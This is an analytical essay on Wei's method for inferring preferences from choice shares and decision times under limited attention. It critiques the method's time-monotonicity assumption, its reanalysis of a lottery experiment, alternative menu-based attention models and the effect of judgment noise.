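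Satisficing, in which a person looks at options one by one and takes the first that is good enough, satisfies time monotonicity only if later deciders tend to be pickier. Suppose a is worth 2 and b is worth 1, and people look at them in random order. Picky people accept only a, and the rest accept either. A person ends up having noticed only b if they are not picky and happen to see b first. If 80% of early deciders and 20% of late deciders are not picky, the chance of having noticed only b falls from 40% to 10%, as time monotonicity requires. Wei assumes that later deciders are pickier, on the grounds that people who stop later are more patient and have higher standards.

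If people instead lower their standards as they tire, the figures could rise from 10% to 40%. Time monotonicity would then fail, and more of the late deciders would choose the worse option. The assumption therefore concerns who decides late as well as how much each person sees.

### The worst options cannot gain

By Wei's Proposition 1, for any k, the total share choosing one of the k worst options cannot rise with decision time. This is because a person chooses one of the k worst options exactly when they have noticed nothing better than those k. The probability of this is α(A|t), where A is the set of the k worst options, and it never rises with t under time monotonicity.

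So the share choosing the best option can never fall, and the share choosing the worst can never rise. The share choosing an option in the middle can move either way, because it gains people who had noticed only worse options and loses people who go on to notice better ones.

The converse also holds. If choice shares satisfy the condition for some ranking, an attention rule that satisfies time monotonicity can reproduce them exactly. In one such rule, everyone who chooses an option has noticed that option and all the worse ones, and nothing else. The condition therefore contains everything that choices and decision times can reveal about a common ranking under Wei's assumptions.

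With two options, the better one has a larger share among late deciders than among early deciders. If 95% of early deciders and 90% of late deciders choose b, then a is better, even though most people choose b. If the shares are constant, the data are consistent with either ranking. In the case where only a quarter of people notice the better option, Proposition 1 doesn't rank the options, whereas the methods based on decision times rank them wrongly.

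### Rejecting rankings one by one

To use the proposition, an analyst rejects any ranking for which the total share of the k worst options ever rises, for any k. Any remaining ranking could be the true one.

Wei illustrates this with three options that everyone ranks a, b, c from best to worst, though the analyst sees only their choices. Early on, people have noticed only b and c, so everyone chooses b. Later they have noticed all three, and everyone chooses a.

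| Ranking, best first | Share of the worst option | Share of the two worst | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0% → 0% | 100% → 0% | survives |
| a, c, b | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | survives |
| c, a, b | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% | survives |
| b, a, c | 0% → 0% | 0% → 100% | rejected |
| b, c, a | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | rejected |
| c, b, a | 0% → 100% | 100% → 100% | rejected |

The three surviving rankings all put a above b, and we can infer nothing more from the data. Wei concludes that the ranking must be a, b, c because nobody ever chooses c, but c may never have been noticed. If people had noticed only b at the early time, and only a and b later, they would have made the same choices even if c were the best of the three. Wei's conclusion contradicts Wei's theorem, under which every ranking that passes the test is compatible with the data.

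Adding the assumption that everyone eventually notices every option would rule out the ranking c, a, b (best first), because late deciders with that ranking would choose c. It would not rule out a, c, b, because people could have noticed only b at first and all three options later, when they would choose a over c.

### When people differ in taste

Wei then lets people rank the options differently. The share of people with each ranking must be the same at every decision time, which Wei calls preference stability, but people with different rankings may notice different things. If p(r) is the share of people with ranking r,

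π(a|t) = the sum over all rankings r of p(r) × the chance that a is the best option noticed by a person with ranking r

Choices and decision times reveal much less about preferences when tastes differ across people. Suppose there are two options, a and b, and the share choosing a rises from 40% among early deciders to 60% among late ones. If everyone had the same tastes, we could conclude that they prefer a. If tastes differ, the 20-point rise can come only from people who prefer a but would have missed it had they decided early, so at least 20% of people prefer a. Any share from 20% to 100% fits the data. If the share is 20%, half of the 80% who prefer b miss it whether they decide early or late, and so choose a.

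Wei acknowledges that the model has more unknowns than choice shares, so it does not yield a unique answer. To estimate preferences, Wei simulates many attention rules that satisfy time monotonicity, finds the best-fitting preference shares under each, and keeps the combination of rule and shares that fits the data best. This gives one estimate from what may be a wide set of possible answers.

### The lottery experiment

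The data come from an online experiment in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* (Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues, 2018), in which 2,135 people in the United States made 12,297 choices among lotteries. A safe payment of 12 tokens was always available, and participants received it if they skipped the task. Of the five lotteries, lottery 1 paid 50 tokens or nothing with equal chances, lottery 2 paid 30 or 10, and lottery 5, the most complicated, had five possible prizes from 0 to 48.

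The researchers made the lotteries take effort to consider by replacing each prize with an arithmetic problem. Every participant faced the same menu three times, with long problems, then shorter ones, then plain numbers. Participants chose the safe payment 16 percentage points more often when the effort was high than when it was low. Because the lotteries had not changed, this is good evidence that participants ignored some of them.

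Wei uses only the choices from the full menu, which 171 people faced, and sorts them into six groups by decision time. The first group contains choices made in zero seconds.

| Group, fastest first | Safe payment | Lottery 1 | Lottery 2 | Lottery 3 | Lottery 4 | Lottery 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 22% | 14% | 20% | 14% | 17% | 11% |
| 3 | 8% | 15% | 33% | 20% | 13% | 10% |
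| 4 | 11% | 14% | 46% | 12% | 5% | 11% |
| 5 | 5% | 21% | 40% | 11% | 2% | 21% |
| 6 | 10% | 14% | 31% | 17% | 11% | 17% |

Ignoring sampling error, no single ranking shared by all participants fits these figures, because the model doesn't allow the best option's share to fall, and every option's share falls somewhere. For example, the share choosing lottery 2 rises to 46% and then drops to 31%. Some of this is chance, because a share in one of these groups has a standard error of up to five percentage points. But people probably do differ in their taste for risk, so Wei needs the version of the model that allows different rankings.

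To limit the number of rankings, Wei assumes a standard formula for attitudes to risk with a single parameter, σ, which is higher for people who dislike risk more. With σ between −1 and 1, the formula allows only six rankings of the five lotteries. The last column below gives the estimates of Aguiar and colleagues, who used choices from all menus and ignored decision times. They assumed logit attention, which gives each possible consideration set a fixed weight. The probability of a set is its weight divided by the total weight of the sets that the menu allows.

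| Ranking of lotteries, best first | Range of σ | Wei, from decision times | From changes of menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 3, 5, 2 | below 0.229 | 30.2% | 30.5% |
| 4, 1, 5, 3, 2 | 0.229 to 0.261 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 4, 5, 1, 3, 2 | 0.261 to 0.273 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 5, 4, 2, 3, 1 | 0.273 to 0.283 | 23.0% | 4.9% |
| 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.283 to 0.300 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 2, 5, 3, 4, 1 | above 0.300 | 46.8% | 49.9% |

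The two methods agree closely on the most common rankings but differ on lottery 5, which is the favourite of 23% of people in Wei's estimate and about 10% in the other. Wei suggests that many people would like lottery 5 but avoid considering it because it looks complicated, and that decision times reveal this. Aguiar and colleagues also found that lottery 5 received the least attention at high cost.

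The figure of 23% is hard to believe. It implies that nearly a quarter of the population falls in a band of σ only 0.01 wide, with nobody in the bands on either side. It also rises to 32% when Wei drops the assumption that everyone ranks the safe payment last, while the share for the most cautious ranking falls from 47% to 42%. The comparison figure is no more reliable, because four identical estimates of 4.9% look more like a lower limit in the estimation procedure than four separate findings.

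### What the test could detect

Wei also tests whether the data could have come from the model and does not reject it (p = 0.245). This is weak support, because the test uses the simulated attention rule that best fits the same data. Treating that rule as if it had been known in advance makes the model look better than it should. Wei notes that a rejection would also have been weak evidence against the model, since it would have ruled out only one attention rule.

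The model is also very flexible. With the safe payment always noticed, there are 32 possible consideration sets. Across six rankings and the five groups after the first, this gives 930 free probabilities, which time monotonicity restricts only by inequalities. The model uses these probabilities to fit 25 free choice shares, so a good fit is likely whether or not the model is true.

Another problem is that Wei describes the data as 171 observations, but the published shares imply many more. In the second group, for example, lottery 4 has a share of 0.173469, which is 17/98, and the other shares are also multiples of 1/98, so the group has at least 98 choices. The same check gives at least 98 choices in each of the third and fourth groups, 96 in the fifth and 100 in the sixth, for a total of at least 490 in the second to sixth groups. Since 171 people choosing three times each make 513 choices,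 Wei almost certainly pooled the three cost levels, which leaves 23 choices in the first group.

Pooling the cost levels would undermine time monotonicity. Each step up in cost added about 13 seconds to the average decision in the whole experiment, so the slower groups probably contain more high-cost choices. Aguiar and colleagues estimate that 21% of people considered every lottery at high cost, 62% at medium cost and 91% at low cost. At least 32% missed lottery 5 at high cost, compared with at most 9% at low cost. So the chance of having missed lottery 5 would rise with decision time, the opposite of what Wei assumes.

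People also saw the low-cost version last, after they had seen the same lotteries twice, so some of the fastest choices may come from the best-informed people. Pooling puts the same person's choices in several time groups, but the test treats the choices as independent. Analysing each cost level separately would remove these problems, but with 171 choices in six groups the shares would be very imprecise.

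A better check would use options whose ranking the researcher already knows, such as the sums of money in the experiment on provisional choices. If the method failed to rank $20 above $10, an unusual taste for risk could not explain the failure.

### Reading preferences from changes of menu

Models that use menu changes instead of decision times also need an assumption about attention, and two plausible assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions from the same change in choices.

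In their random attention model, Cattaneo and colleagues assume that removing an option cannot make any consideration set that excludes it less likely. If removing b lowers the share of people choosing a, the drop cannot come from people who chose a without noticing b. Some people must therefore have noticed both options and chosen a, so a is better than b.

In their example, a customer who shops on several devices prefers product c to a, and a to b. The tablet's search page lists b first and has room for two products, so the customer sees b and a, and buys a. When b is unavailable, c moves onto the page and the customer buys c instead. Across all devices, removing b cuts a's share of choices from 50% to 15%. The analyst correctly concludes that the customer prefers a to b, but learns nothing about c. An analyst who assumed logit attention would have ranked c last, although it is the customer's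 favourite.

The random attention model reveals no preferences if removing an option never lowers the share of any other. Choices from Manzini and Mariotti's model always have this property. Their model still gives a complete ranking because it makes a stronger assumption, that each option has the same chance of being noticed in every menu. In the lottery experiment, tests did not reject this assumption in the high-cost condition, but they did reject it in the low-cost condition and in the pooled data.

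The second assumption, made by Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues (2026) in *Attention Overload*, is that any single option's chance of being noticed cannot rise when the menu grows. This fits the eye-tracking experiments in which people looked at a smaller share of the snacks on larger displays. Suppose that people choose *a* less often from the pair *a* and *b* than from a larger menu containing both. If *a* were better than *b*, everyone who noticed *a* in the pair would choose it, and at least as many people would notice it there as in the larger menu. People would then choose *a* at least as often from the pair as from the larger menu. Since they don't, *b* must be better than *a*.

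Applied to the following shares, the two assumptions conflict.

| Menu | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| a and b | 80% | 20% | – |
| a and c | 80% | – | 20% |
| b and c | – | 50% | 50% |

Removing c lowers b's share from 30% to 20%, and removing b does the same to c. Under random attention, b would have to be better than c and c better than b, so the model is wrong for these data. Under attention overload, a is better than both, and the order of b and c is undetermined.

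Time monotonicity is also a restriction that nobody can check from choices alone, and it is closely related to attention overload. If Wei required only that each option's own chance of being noticed never fall with time, the top option's share still could not fall. But the rest of Proposition 1 would not follow, as the example with half the people moving to c shows.

Differences in taste weaken the menu methods as well. Kashaev and Aguiar (2021), in *A Random Attention and Utility Model*, combine the random attention assumption with varying preferences, but they need data from several menus and must assume that the distribution of preferences is stable, much as Wei assumes it is stable over time. Cattaneo and colleagues handle varying preferences by using the order in which people see the options. In an experiment on modes of travel, their estimates did not differ significantly from participants'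 separately reported rankings in any of six pairwise comparisons. This is stronger evidence than Wei's comparison of two estimates, because neither of those is known to be right.

### Noise can reverse the conclusion

Proposition 1 depends on people never misjudging the options they have noticed. In the random attention span model, noticing a worse option never changes a choice, but it sometimes does if there is any noise in people's judgments.

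Suppose everyone notices a, the better option, at once and b gradually, and 5% of those who have noticed both choose b by mistake. The share choosing b then rises from 0% to 5% as more people notice it. With enough data, an analyst would reject the true ranking and accept the reverse. In general, if a fraction e of people who have noticed both options make a mistake, the true ranking survives only if

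fall in the chance of having missed the better option ≥ e/(1 − e) × fall in the chance of having missed the worse one

The factor is 1/19 when 5% of choices are mistakes, so the method works unless people notice the better option almost entirely at the start. The factor rises to more than a third when 27% of choices are mistakes, as in the standard drift-diffusion example.

In the drift-diffusion model with late noticing, whether Proposition 1 gives the right answer can depend on which option people notice late. In the running example, they notice the better option late, the share choosing it rises with decision time, and Proposition 1 gives the right answer, unlike the methods that assume full noticing. In the case with drifts of 2 and 1, people notice the worse option late, so the share choosing that option rises with decision time and Proposition 1 gives the wrong answer.

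Errors can also arise because people who notice both options decide faster than those who notice one. In the group where half never notice b, this difference in speed breaks time monotonicity among those who decide at each moment. Under strict gating, the share choosing a rises from 37% at time 0.2 to 76% at time 1, so Proposition 1 ranks a above b, even though b's drift is three times as large.

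Even when everyone notices everything, a shrinking threshold reverses the ranking. With a constant drift of 1 in favour of a and σ = 1, a threshold that shrinks from 2 to 0.5 raises the share choosing b from 12% to 38%. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) calls this pattern, in which earlier decisions are better than later ones, *speed–accuracy complementarity*. It also occurs outside the laboratory. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) reports that players of a board game made worse moves the longer they took, and attributes this to their uncertainty about how good each move was.

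The condition of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, which uses cumulative totals of choices, leads to the right preference when the threshold shrinks over time. In the running example it leads to the wrong one, and Proposition 1 is correct. An analyst who has only choices and decision times must therefore assume either that late deciders have mainly noticed more options or that they have mainly faced harder comparisons.
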